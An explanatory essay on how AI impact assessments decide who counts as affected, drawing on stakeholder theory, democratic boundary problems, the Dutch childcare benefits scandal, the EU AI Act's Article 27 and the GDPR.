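# Deciding who counts as affected by an AI deployment

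## What it means to be affected, and what depends on the answer

An impact assessment of an AI system is a structured study, usually made before the system goes into use, of what it may do to people and how the organisation responsible will prevent harm. Assessors must decide early whose interests to examine. The people who operate the system are easier to identify than others with a stake in it, such as the relatives of someone it helps to judge, or a firm that relies on its output without having bought the system. An *affected party* is anyone whose interests the system changes enough to pass the test the assessors have chosen, and several rival tests exist.

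Much of the vocabulary comes from business studies. Freeman introduced the idea of the stakeholder in 1984, in writing about corporate strategy. In the wide sense described in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026), a stakeholder is anyone who can affect a firm's purpose or is affected by it. The narrow sense includes only those whose support the firm needs to exist. Designers of computer systems later adopted the idea, replacing the firm with the system.

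Each assessment covers one *deployment*, meaning one AI system put to one use by one organisation in one setting. If a bank uses a credit model for mortgages and a shop uses the same model for instalment plans, these are two deployments, and they may affect different parties.

### The people around one credit score

Suppose that a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications. The software company that developed the system and supplies it under its own name is the *provider*. The bank is the *deployer* because it puts the system to use. A loan officer types in the details, reads the score and grants or refuses the loan. The officer is a *user*, meaning a person who operates the system or knowingly interacts with it, and everyone else is a *non-user*. The applicant is the *decision subject* because the system helps to decide something about her, whether or not she ever interacts with it.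 Her partner and children, who would live in the flat that the loan is for, are *third parties*, meaning non-users about whom the system decides nothing. If a second lender obtains the score and refuses her because of it, that lender is a *downstream agent*, meaning a person, organisation or AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) that acts on a deployment's outputs without being its user.

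There is some evidence that credit decisions affect the applicant's children, who did not apply themselves. Braxton, Chikhale and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational Mobility and Credit*, linked the credit reports of American parents to their children's later earnings. They estimate that 10% more unused credit on cards and similar accounts, while a child was between 8 and 18, raised that child's earnings at ages 25 to 35 by 0.5 to 0.6%. Parents with more credit also spent more on childcare. The effect is small, and it concerns credit limits in general, not AI scores. One of the two methods used to estimate it relies on bankruptcy marks disappearing from parents' files, and the economists calculate that this method overstates the effect by about 22%.

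The second lender has a close counterpart in Germany. SCHUFA, a private company, sells credit information to banks, including scores that predict, for example, whether a person will repay. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) reports the ruling that scoring counts as an automated individual decision, which EU data protection law prohibits in principle, insofar as the banks that receive the score give it a determining role in granting credit. The law's treatment of the company that made the score therefore depends partly on how the banks use it.

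It is less clear how often one refusal leads to another. Some critics warn that if a single algorithm makes all decisions of one type, the same people may be shut out everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether this arrangement raises that risk. An assessor would do better to find out who receives the score and how much weight they give it than to assume either answer.

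One person can hold several of these roles. A loan officer who applies for a loan at her own bank is a user in her job and a decision subject as an applicant. An applicant who fills in an online form knowing that a model will score it is also both, but if nobody has told her about the model, she is a decision subject and a non-user. *Value Sensitive Design*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, a founding text on building human values into technology, gives the example of an urban planner who works with a simulation of the region and also lives there. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed twelve researchers, developers, activists and data workers for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, and many of them fitted more than one description. A list arranged by role will therefore include some people more than once, which is harmless unless someone adds up the rows to get a headcount.

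Other papers group people differently. *Value Sensitive Design* distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without doing so. Under that scheme, the loan officer and the second lender are both direct stakeholders because they handle the score, while an applicant who never sees it is an indirect stakeholder, as are her children. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) distinguishes "decision makers", including people who process loan applications, from "decision subjects". *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) counts an immigration officer who oversees an automated passport gate as a user, but not the passenger who walks through it. *AI Harmonics* (2025) counts job and visa applicants as users if they consciously interact with a system. Anyone who compares two assessments has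 to check what "user" means in each before concluding that one of them left somebody out.

### What being counted brings

Being counted as affected can bring several benefits. The simplest is notice, such as the bank telling the applicant that a model scored her. Another is inclusion in tests. The bank can find out whether the model makes more mistakes about older applicants only if its test data contain enough of them. In *ECHO*, a method for anticipating harm from AI, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) point out that unrepresentative test data leave such disparities unnoticed. People who are counted may also be consulted before launch, have a way to complain afterwards, and receive compensation if they are harmed. The law guarantees some of these benefits to some people, and the deployer decides whether to provide the rest.

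These benefits depend on one another to some extent. Ajmani and colleagues describe participation in AI as a ladder with three rungs, on which a person must first have information, can then consent or refuse, and only after that can shape the outcome. They are concerned with people whose relationship to an AI system is indirect, who often lack even the information. The applicant's partner is in that position, so he cannot complain about a score nobody has mentioned to him.

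The benefits of being counted as affected do not all require the same list of people. Notice takes little effort, since one sentence on a form reaches every applicant. An accuracy test needs categories of people rather than names, and it leaves out the applicant's children because the model predicts nothing about them. Consultation may involve a few dozen people who can speak for many. A complaints desk works best when it is open to anyone, since a complaint from somebody outside the list is a sign that the list has a gap. Compensation requires names, evidence and amounts, so its eligibility conditions are usually the strictest.

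The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much such lists can differ. The case concerns redress after harm rather than assessment before it, but it is useful here whatever part software played. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), parents lost their benefits between 2004 and 2019 and had to repay everything they had received, sometimes over the smallest mistakes. The tax office had wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud. One parent applies for the benefit, so the decisions concerned only that parent, but the harm spread to the rest of the family. Social workers removed over 1,600 children from their homes, and marriages broke up.

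At first, compensation went to the parent who had applied for the allowance, who received €30,000 intended for the whole household. The money did not always reach a partner who had since left, according to *Former allowance partner scheme*, a page by UHT, the government body that runs the redress. In October 2021 the cabinet set aside €1.3 billion for children and former partners. NL Times' *Children hurt in tax office benefits scandal will get compensation* (2021) puts the expected number of children at about 95,000. The scheme for former partners, which pays €10,000 each, did not start until September 2023. Children receive between €2,000 and €10,000 depending on age. According to UHT's *Child scheme*, most of them get a letter without having to apply, and affected children had an important say in designing the scheme and setting the amounts.

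These third parties got notice, consultation and compensation, but on separate lists with separate conditions. For instance, a former partner qualifies only if the couple separated before the first payment arrived.

### Too narrow and too wide

If a list of affected people is too narrow, nobody looks for or plans to prevent harm to the people left out. *Value Sensitive Design* gives the example of computerised medical records, whose designers often had insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses in mind but paid too little regard to patients' privacy. Most of the publicly reported incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) harmed people or organisations that had not directly or intentionally interacted with the system, so a list of users alone would leave out many of those harmed.

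The reports that companies file with the US securities regulator show how much a narrow list of affected parties can miss. Companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so harm to anyone else appears only if it bears on the company's finances. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. It counted an incident as missed if its type of risk appeared neither in the filings in force when the incident began nor in those that followed. The filings missed 41% of the incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society.

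In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to the company's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. The filings covered the first type of risk but did not mention the second.

Investors' lists have grown longer since, and the share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the share has hardly changed for harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes and the distribution of power, where filings missed 96% of incidents from 2024 onwards. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because identifiable victims of discrimination or privacy violations can complain, seek compensation or take their business elsewhere, and so become a cost to the company, whereas harm to the public at large rarely gives any individual a claim. This is a plausible interpretation, but they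 observed disclosures, not costs. Securities filings were also never meant to be impact assessments. The bank can therefore draw only a limited lesson. If it asks only who could cost it money, it will probably list the applicant but not her children.

There is no natural place to stop adding names to a list of affected people. *Value Sensitive Design* concedes that for some designs one could probably claim every human as an indirect stakeholder. Ajmani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about a system that helps judges sentence offenders by predicting who will reoffend. If the system predicts too much reoffending, more people go to prison, and the owner of a for-profit prison earns more. The owner is therefore a stakeholder, and on the usual reading designers should value his perspective, which Ajmani and colleagues treat as absurd. Their argument counts against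 using a single list for every purpose, but it is weaker if an assessment can record that the prison owner stands to gain, which is worth knowing, without inviting him to help design the system.

A more practical problem with a long list is the work it creates. For a trial of *ECHO* on a hiring tool, a language model proposed thirteen stakeholders, including applicants' families, current employees and trade unions. Tantalaki and colleagues kept four, for "clarity and survey feasibility": applicants, applicants from marginalised groups, the developer and the hiring company. Their method requires a short scenario for each stakeholder and each of five kinds of bias, so thirteen stakeholders would have meant 65 scenarios for hiring alone, compared with 20 for four. The cut removed all the third parties, but it is understandable, because an assessor with time for only 20 scenarios would examine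 each of the thirteen stakeholders badly.

The cost of including too many people is easier to see when they receive compensation. The Dutch government at first expected several thousand victims of the benefits scandal but ended up paying 44,000 people. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) reports that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to sources of the newspaper NRC. At €30,000 or more each, their payments would total at least €600 million. The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, but said it could draw no well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file. The children's scheme had a similar problem. *Kids unaffected by benefits scandal also receiving thousands in compensation* (NL Times, 2023) reports that some recipients did not even know the parent concerned.

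None of this shows that the worst-hit families waited longer as a result. The leaning was also partly deliberate, because the government had already treated parents unfairly once and chose to believe those who said they had never received a warning letter. Whether that was a mistake depends on how one weighs a wrongful payment against a wrongful refusal. If the list had only determined who was notified, the same generosity would have done almost no harm.

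*Value Sensitive Design* suggests giving priority, among indirect stakeholders, to those who are strongly affected and to large groups that are moderately affected. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026) repeats this rule of thumb almost unchanged. The children of loan applicants might qualify as a large group, since the effect on each child is slight but a large bank has many applicants with children. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) see no formula for choosing. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, they suggest asking who has little voice in design decisions and who is most likely to suffer harm in the short or long term, then involving the most consequential groups early.

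### The order of work

The assessors first choose a test of who counts and write it down before they have any names, so that nobody can fit the test to a convenient list. Next they find out which parties the law obliges them to consider, whatever the result of their own test. They then trace the deployment's effects outwards, in the bank's case from the score to the applicant, her household and the second lender. Tracing from a desk misses people, so the assessors also search separately for anyone missing. They then count the parties and apply a *cut-off rule*, which states when to stop adding more. They also keep an *exclusion record*, which lists each group they considered and left out, with the reason. Last, they check the result, partly by comparing it with the rules on who may complain and who has *standing*, the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. They may have to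 repeat earlier steps. For example, if the final check turns up a landlord who also buys the scores, the bank has to go back and trace what happens to the tenants.

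## Choosing the test of who counts

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a tool that ranks applications for warehouse jobs. The chain could count only the decision subjects, who are the applicants. It could count everyone whose interests the tool affects, which adds the applicants' families and the agency that used to supply temporary staff. It could count only people with a right at stake, such as an applicant whom the tool marks down because of a disability. Or it could count everyone who faces a risk above a stated level, in which case the list depends on the risk estimates.

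Most arguments about these tests come from political philosophy, where the question is who should have a vote. Being on an assessor's list gives a person much less than a vote does. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, distinguish active influence, such as voting or speaking at a council meeting, from passive influence, which people have when decision makers must review how a decision affects them. An impact assessment mostly provides passive influence, so some objections to giving people a vote have less force against listing them.

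### The boundary problem

In 1983 the American political scientist Frederick Whelan gave the name *boundary problem* to a difficulty in the theory of democracy. A group cannot settle by vote who belongs to it, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote, and an earlier vote would raise the same question. Whelan concluded that democracy has limits here, and hoped that admitting this would moderate some of the claims people make for it. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that Whelan overlooked the difference between democracy as a method of deciding and democracy as an ideal. The method requires a list of voters before it can start, but anyone can judge a proposed list against the ideal without taking a vote.

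The supermarket faces the same problem on a small scale. It could ask applicants whom else to consult, but it would first have to choose which applicants to ask. If Arrhenius is right, the supermarket can draft the list itself and then judge the draft by a principle.

The best-known candidate is the *all-affected principle*, which gives everyone affected by a decision some influence over it. Fung and Gray trace it to a maxim in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its modern form, thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also saw that it might have odd results, such as giving people who pay more tax a larger say. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should vote in American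 elections.

The principle is attractive because decisions often harm people the decision maker has no authority over. The philosopher Robert Goodin made this point in a 2007 article on who should have the vote. His example, according to a reader's notes on *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2021), was a national fishing quota, which binds only the country's own fishermen but affects all other fishermen too.

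### Goodin's argument

Goodin's article is best known for showing that the principle is circular if read in the obvious way, on which a decision affects the people whose situation it actually changes. Who those people are depends on which option is chosen, which in turn depends on who takes part in choosing. So nobody can list the participants until they have already made the decision.

If the chain tells the hiring tool to favour recent work experience, people returning from a long illness lose out. If it favours applicants who can work any shift, lone parents lose out. If the chain consulted only the people its final settings would harm, it would have to choose those settings before consulting anyone, which would make the consultation pointless. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, makes the same point with a choice between two options, one of which would affect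 person A and the other person B. Intuitively, both should have a say, whichever option is chosen.

Goodin therefore replaces "actually affected" with "possibly affected". But the choice of which options to consider also affects people, so the principle in *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) covers everyone who will probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". As Lagerspetz explains, any dollar or hour spent on one thing could have gone to something else, so almost everyone has a possible interest in almost every decision. The supermarket, for example, could have spent the price of the tool on higher wages or cheaper bread. Goodin accepts that, ideally, everyone in the world should be able to vote on everything, though he doubts that this is politically possible.

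Goodin also argues that including too many people does no harm. If people vote purely on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and make no difference to the result. Lagerspetz objects that real voters act on trivial interests, mistakes and prejudices, and imagines a thousand affected people voting alongside a million unaffected ones. Even random votes would not cancel out exactly. If each of the million tossed a coin, their votes would typically favour one side by around 1,000, as many as the whole affected group. A unanimous thousand would then lose about one time in six, and a thousand split 600 to 400 would lose about four times in ten. A consultation can go wrong in the same way. If the supermarket surveyed its shoppers along with its applicants, the shoppers' views on prices could easily outweigh the applicants' views on the tool.

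Lagerspetz's second objection matters more to an assessor. The all-affected principle appealed to people because it seemed to show where to draw a boundary. But if the ideal group is all of humanity, every workable group falls short, and the principle gives no reason to prefer one to another. The next largest group is not necessarily the next best. For example, the principle gives a chain that cannot consult the whole world no reason to consult its whole town rather than its applicants.

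An assessor can keep most of what is right in Goodin's argument by working from a fixed list of options. The chain writes down the options it is seriously considering, including not using the tool, and counts everyone whom any of them might affect. This brings in the lone parents and the people returning from illness, but not everyone who buys bread. But whoever writes the list has a good deal of power over who counts, so the assessment should include the list and say who wrote it.

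### Subjection instead of effects

Other philosophers would replace the principle with the *all-subjected principle*, which holds that the people subject to the authority making a decision should have a say in it. Lagerspetz links this principle to historical campaigns for the vote. During the French Revolution, the feminist Olympe de Gouges argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. The all-subjected principle seems to avoid Goodin's circle, because a country's laws bind the same residents whatever the next law contains.

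In an AI deployment, the nearest equivalent is to count the decision subjects. The comparison is loose, since a supermarket chain cannot command its applicants. But counting decision subjects still has the practical advantage that the chain knows who they are before it ranks them.

The people a decision binds can be different from the people it affects. Lagerspetz says that many of Finland's laws make little practical difference to him, a middle-aged academic with few possessions, though he is bound by them. The foreign fishermen in Goodin's example are affected by a decision that doesn't bind them. For the hiring tool, a subjection test leaves out the temporary staff agency and the applicants' families, however much they stand to lose.

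*Who Should Decide?* (2024) also questions whether being subject to a decision entitles anyone to a say in it. A householder may keep an intruder out of her flat without giving him a say, and a teacher may set an exam without letting her pupils vote on it. The principle also doesn't necessarily keep the group of people with a say small. Under American law, anyone who steals on American territory is liable to punishment, and in that sense the law applies even to people who will never go there.

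Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the most credible version of the all-subjected principle and still find serious difficulties. They suggest treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle, which they think must supplement it anyway. The decision subjects are therefore a good group for an assessor to start with, but they rarely include everyone affected.

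### Rights and risks

A decision can affect a person deeply without giving her any claim to influence it. *Who Should Decide?* takes an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a rejected suitor suffers greatly but has no right to a say in whom the other person marries. Similarly, it would be absurd to let job candidates vote on who gets the job. The selectors should treat every candidate professionally and fairly, but they should not even weigh each candidate's interest in getting the job.

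Applicants still belong on the supermarket's list. How badly each of them needs the money is irrelevant when the chain chooses between two applicants, but whether and how to use the tool is a separate decision. All applicants have an interest in the tool's accuracy and fairness, and the chain can weigh that interest in the second decision without giving any of them a job.

A rights test fits cases like these. Nobody has a right to the job, but an applicant may have a right not to be rejected because of her religion or a disability. The test also prevents many small preferences from outweighing a serious wrong to a few people. However, it misses the many harms that violate no right. If the tool rejected good applicants at random, it would not discriminate against anyone, but some of those applicants might go months without wages. People also disagree about what some rights include, so two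 assessors could apply the test honestly and produce different lists of affected people.

*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* offers a middle option, which limits the principle to essential interests, those that affect people's self-determination and self-development. The more these interests are at stake, the stronger a person's claim. Work is probably an essential interest for most people, so an applicant rejected at random would count, but a shopper who would like cheaper bread probably would not.

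Under a risk test, a person counts if her chance of suffering a stated harm is above a stated level. Assessors can apply the test before any harm happens, so it avoids Goodin's circle as long as they have already fixed the options. Lagerspetz's version of the all-affected principle similarly covers people whose interests a decision is likely to affect significantly.

A risk test can still miss a lot of harm if each person's risk is small. Suppose the threshold is a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly losing a job offer. If a national job site has 10 million users who each face a 1 in 5,000 chance, about 2,000 of them would wrongly lose an offer, but none would count as affected. At a firm with 200 applicants who each face a 1 in 100 chance, all 200 would count, although only about two would be harmed. Assessors who use this test should therefore consider the expected number of people harmed as well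 as each person's risk.

The four tests will sometimes give different results for a group, and the evidence may be too thin to settle the matter. In these cases, *presumptive inclusion* treats the group as included and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave it out. Some democratic theorists apply this rule to voting, arguing for instance that children should have the vote unless there is a good reason against it. In an assessment, any group with a plausible route to harm would stay on the list until someone entered a reason for removing it in the exclusion record. The rule makes careless exclusions harder, but it lengthens the list and doesn't help groups that nobody has thought of.

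### Ranking by power, legitimacy and urgency

Managers often rank stakeholders instead of deciding who is in or out. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, identify three attributes a stakeholder may have. Power is the ability to make the organisation do what it would not otherwise do. A claim has legitimacy if people generally regard it as proper, and urgency if it matters a great deal to the claimant and cannot wait. A stakeholder may have one, two or all three attributes, which makes seven possible combinations. The more attributes managers see in a stakeholder, the higher its *salience*, meaning the priority they give to its claims.

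If the supermarket's managers used this test, the head of the warehouse, who needs staff by Monday, would have all three attributes. A good applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected would have two, because her claim is legitimate and urgent but she has no power. An important supplier who insists on an interview for his nephew would also have two, power and urgency, although his claim isn't legitimate. Counting attributes therefore puts the applicant level with the supplier and below the head of the warehouse, only because she cannot make trouble for the company. If she never learns that a tool rejected her, the managers may not see her claim as urgent either.

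People without a formal role in a system sometimes find a way to exert power. Ajmani and colleagues mention the volunteer moderators of the discussion site Reddit, who closed more than 8,000 forums to the public to protest the company's data deals with AI firms. Rejected job applicants lack this kind of power because they do not know one another and do not run anything comparable that they could shut down.

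Mitchell and colleagues don't deserve all the blame for this, because salience concerns the attention that managers give, which may differ from what they owe. An assessor can even use the ranking in reverse. Powerful groups will usually make themselves heard without help, so the assessor most needs to seek out groups with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power.

### Boundary critique

*Boundary critique* puts these groups in a separate category. The social scientist Werner Ulrich developed it in the 1980s as part of a method called critical systems heuristics. *Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020) distinguishes the people involved in a system, who benefit from it, control it or supply its expertise, from those who are affected but not involved. It sets out twelve questions, the last three of which concern the second group.

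| Source of influence | Who? | What is at stake? | What is the main difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 1. Whose interests does the system serve? | 2. What is its purpose? | 3. What counts as success? |
| Control | 4. Who controls the conditions for success? | 5. Which of those conditions do they control? | 6. Which lie outside their control? |
| Knowledge | 7. Who provides the expertise? | 8. Which knowledge and skills are relevant? | 9. What do people rely on as an assurance of success? |
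| Legitimacy | 10. Who speaks for people whom the system harms but does not involve? | 11. What chance do those people have to express their interests and to get free of the system's worldview? | 12. What room is there to reconcile different worldviews? |

Each question can also be asked about how things ought to be. Ulrich and Reynolds find that many people, especially in groups, prefer to start with the "ought" answers. If the two answers to a question differ, the assessors need to discuss the difference.

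For the hiring tool, answering question 3 might show that the chain measures success by the hours saved on each vacancy. It ought to count wrongly rejected applicants too, but they are missing from its staff records because it never employed them. The "ought" form of question 6 concerns what should stay outside the managers' control so that they remain accountable. One answer is an outside auditor's access to rejected applications. On question 9, the chain may be relying on the provider's accuracy report. Ulrich and Reynolds warn against false assurances, including incomplete expertise, and the report would be a false assurance if the provider had tested the tool only on office jobs.

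Question 10 is the hardest to answer well. At present, perhaps nobody speaks for the rejected applicants. A trade union could, but its members already work for the chain and might prefer the chain to promote from within. Goodin says that guardians, who represent people unable to act for themselves, must know those people's interests and be willing to act on them when their own interests differ. The union knows the applicants' interests but may not be willing to act on them. An adviser at the local job centre might be willing to help applicants but unfamiliar with warehouse work. Lagerspetz adds that speaking for people who cannot authorise their representative is not a form of participation, though it may still improve the decision. Rejected applicants can speak for themselves, so the chain should ask some of them directly and keep stand-ins for people it cannot reach, such as those who will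 apply in five years.

In a comment on Ulrich's *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022), a student who had tried the questions in interviews said that people liked the idea but found the wording inaccessible. Ulrich replied that short versions are enough for most people once they understand the intent. He also insists that no method can determine the right boundary, and that the final choice is a matter for legitimate decision-making. Boundary critique therefore cannot replace a test of who counts, but it is a good way to find people the test has left out.

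### Matching the test to the purpose

When the purpose is to give notice, counting the decision subjects is usually enough, and the organizations in the deployment chain already have their contact details. A public page about the tool would reach some of the other people affected. Presumptive inclusion works well here because giving notice takes little effort.

The chain consults people before it has decided how to use the tool, so it should include everyone who might be affected by the options still being considered. They don't all need an equal say. Fung and Gray point out that parent–teacher associations are normally open to the parents and teachers of one school, who presumably have more at stake than the neighbours. The chain could likewise hold long interviews with applicants and send the staff agency a short questionnaire.

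Rights determine some of the groups to compare in testing, such as equally good applicants with and without a disability. A risk test adds groups that the law may not protect, such as people with long gaps in their work history. It also helps set the sample size, since a rare error will not show up in a few dozen applications.

Compensation is decided after the chain has made its choice, so Goodin's circularity problem no longer arises and it makes sense to ask whom the tool actually harmed. Goodin reaches a similar position. According to the notes on his 2007 article, he suggests that international law could compensate people for the effects of other countries' decisions, since a worldwide vote is impossible. To get compensation from the chain, a person would have to show a real loss linked to the tool and meet the court's own conditions about who may sue.

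One deployment may therefore need two tests, one for consultation and one for compensation, and the two lists may hardly overlap. Lone parents belong on the consultation list while the chain is considering favouring applicants who can work any shift. If it drops the idea, they have lost nothing and have no claim to compensation. An applicant whom the tool rejected because it misread her foreign diploma may have a good claim, even though nobody thought of consulting people like her. If the chain used its consultation list to decide whom to compensate, it would pay the lone parents and reject her claim.

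## The least that laws require an assessment to cover

The law may oblige an organisation to consider people whom its own test leaves out. Suppose the bank's form asked nothing about the refused loan applicant's partner, and the bank has never processed his data. He still loses the flat along with the applicant. Laws differ on whether anyone has to consider him, and several of the best-known rules don't apply to a private bank.

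### Who has to assess under the EU's AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include those that do jobs listed in Annex III to the Act, such as marking exams, sifting job applications or helping to decide who gets state benefits. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

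The bank therefore has to assess its credit model. The supermarket chain that ranks applications for warehouse jobs does not have to assess its tool, even though the Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk, because the chain is a private company that provides no public service. If a city council bought the same tool to hire staff for its own depot, the council would have to assess it, even if the applicants were the same people.

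Article 27 also exempts AI that helps run critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity, so it does not require a grid operator to ask which households might lose power. The credit category leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, so nobody may have had to assess a fraud filter that freezes a customer's account by mistake.

A system used for a purpose listed in Annex III can also avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider makes that judgement. According to the recitals of the July 2026 regulation amending the Act, published on EUR-Lex, the provider must document its reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see it. The bank cannot use this exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and credit scoring is profiling.

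*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumers' federation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. CECU expected the duty to apply from August 2026, but the date has since moved to 2 December 2027.

### How one entry controls the others

An Article 27 assessment has six parts. The deployer describes (a) the process in which it will use the system and (b) how long and how often it will use it. It then lists (c) the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" by that use in the specific context and (d) the specific risks of harm to those categories. The last two parts cover (e) human oversight and (f) what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for complaints.

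Parts (d) and (f) therefore depend on (c). If the bank lists only "loan applicants" under (c), it has to consider only the risks to applicants under (d) and plan only for those risks under (f). It can complete the form correctly without considering the partner. If it lists "loan applicants and the people who would live with them", it must say what the household might lose, such as a flat whose seller won't wait, and what it would do about that. It might offer a quick human review while the seller's offer is still open.

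If the bank's list of affected groups is too short, the provider's information will not correct it. Under (d) the bank must take that information into account, but the parts about particular groups cover how well the system performs on the people it is meant to be used on, who for a credit model are the applicants.

The words "in the specific context" should affect what the assessment says. A refusal matters more in a town with one bank than in a city with twenty, and a lender that mostly serves farmers affects farm workers whom a city lender would not need to consider. But a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment "in similar cases", including one by the provider. A bank that uses the provider's assessment gets a list of affected people drawn up by someone who may not know the town. It would be sensible to reuse the technical parts and write (c) from scratch.

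The deployer must update the assessment if it considers any of the six parts out of date, so the duty depends on the deployer noticing the change. A bank that starts selling its scores to landlords has plainly changed who is affected, but a slow change in who applies is easier to miss.

### Whether "affected" includes the partner

The Act applies to "affected persons that are located in the Union", and the phrase remains in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law. The Act as adopted in 2024 defined 68 terms, but not "affected person".

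An earlier version of the Act defined an affected person as, in substance, any person or group subject to an AI system or otherwise affected by it. The definition was among the amendments that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 as its position for negotiations with the member states' governments (European Parliament, 2024). The law firm bpv Grigorescu, in *New amendments to the proposal for a regulation on artificial intelligence*, paraphrased it as every natural person or group of natural persons, which shows how little the definition excluded. "Otherwise affected" would have covered the partner without much argument. The negotiators left the definition out of the final Act, but that does not prove that they wanted a narrower meaning, since they may have failed to agree on a definition.

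The wording of Article 27 still favours including him. Part (c) refers to people affected by the *use* of the system, which is a wider group than the people it helps make decisions about. Where the Act gives a right to an explanation, it refers to an affected person "subject to a decision". Those extra words would be unnecessary if every affected person were subject to a decision.

There are two obstacles. The effect must be likely, so the bank can leave out remote possibilities. The assessment also concerns fundamental rights, and nobody has a fundamental right to a mortgage. If the model refused the applicant because her income was too low, it is hard to name a right of the partner's that the refusal affected. The partner has a stronger case if the model marked the applicant down because of her ethnic origin. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered an electricity company that had put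 its meters out of reach, six metres or more above the ground, in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma complained, and the court held that the EU's rules against ethnic discrimination can also protect people outside the ethnic group who suffer the same disadvantage. On that reasoning, the partner's own right to equal treatment might be at stake.

The law is probably best read as requiring the bank to list members of the applicant's household as a category wherever discrimination is a realistic risk, as it usually is with credit models. No court has decided this, because the duty does not yet apply. However much a bad score costs the second lender that buys it, (c) clearly does not cover that lender, because it is a company and "natural persons" are human beings.

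According to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI 13*, Parliament's version would also have required assessments to cover detailed plans to reduce harm and the specific risks to marginalised people and vulnerable groups. Larger deployers would have had to try to involve representatives of the people likely to be affected, and give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond. Article 27 of the final Act does not require any consultation. The preamble says only that deployers "could involve" such representatives, along with independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 96*).

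This is weaker than the international standard for companies. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note for EU-funded researchers, traces the assessment back to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under those principles, companies should meaningfully consult potentially affected groups when they assess their impact. The principles are not binding either, but they make consultation a normal part of the assessment.

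### The Commission's draft template

Article 27 sets out what an assessment must contain but gives no method for finding the affected groups. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposed elements for a model template, and the Commission has now drafted an official one. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (European Commission, 16 November 2026) describes the draft as a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1). The Commission's AI Office prepared it with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. An accompanying draft notice explains, among other things, which deployers must carry out an assessment, when, and how their duties relate to the provider's.

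Anyone can comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027. The AI Office has invited deployers to test it on one of their systems, and took expressions of interest until 4 December 2026. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The Commission also plans an online tool for filling it in.

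The wording of the question about affected groups will matter more than its length. Since every deployer must use the same form, most will probably fill in what it requires and add nothing more. Given a single box for "categories of persons affected", a deployer may well write only "applicants". Separate boxes for decision subjects, members of their households and other people who bear the effects would make a deployer either name someone or leave a visible blank. A charity or a bank that wants separate boxes still has time to ask for them.

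### Data protection assessments

The bank must also carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 35 requires one when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, including when extensive automated profiling leads to significant decisions. The assessment focuses on *data subjects*, the identifiable people to whom the data relate.

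Whether the partner counts depends on the part of Article 35. The duty to carry out an assessment arises from a risk to "natural persons", which could include him. The bank's required risk analysis concerns only the rights and freedoms of data subjects, and he is not one. The safeguards must take account of data subjects "and other persons concerned", which includes him. So a careful bank has a basis for protecting him, but it has no duty to assess the risks to him beforehand.

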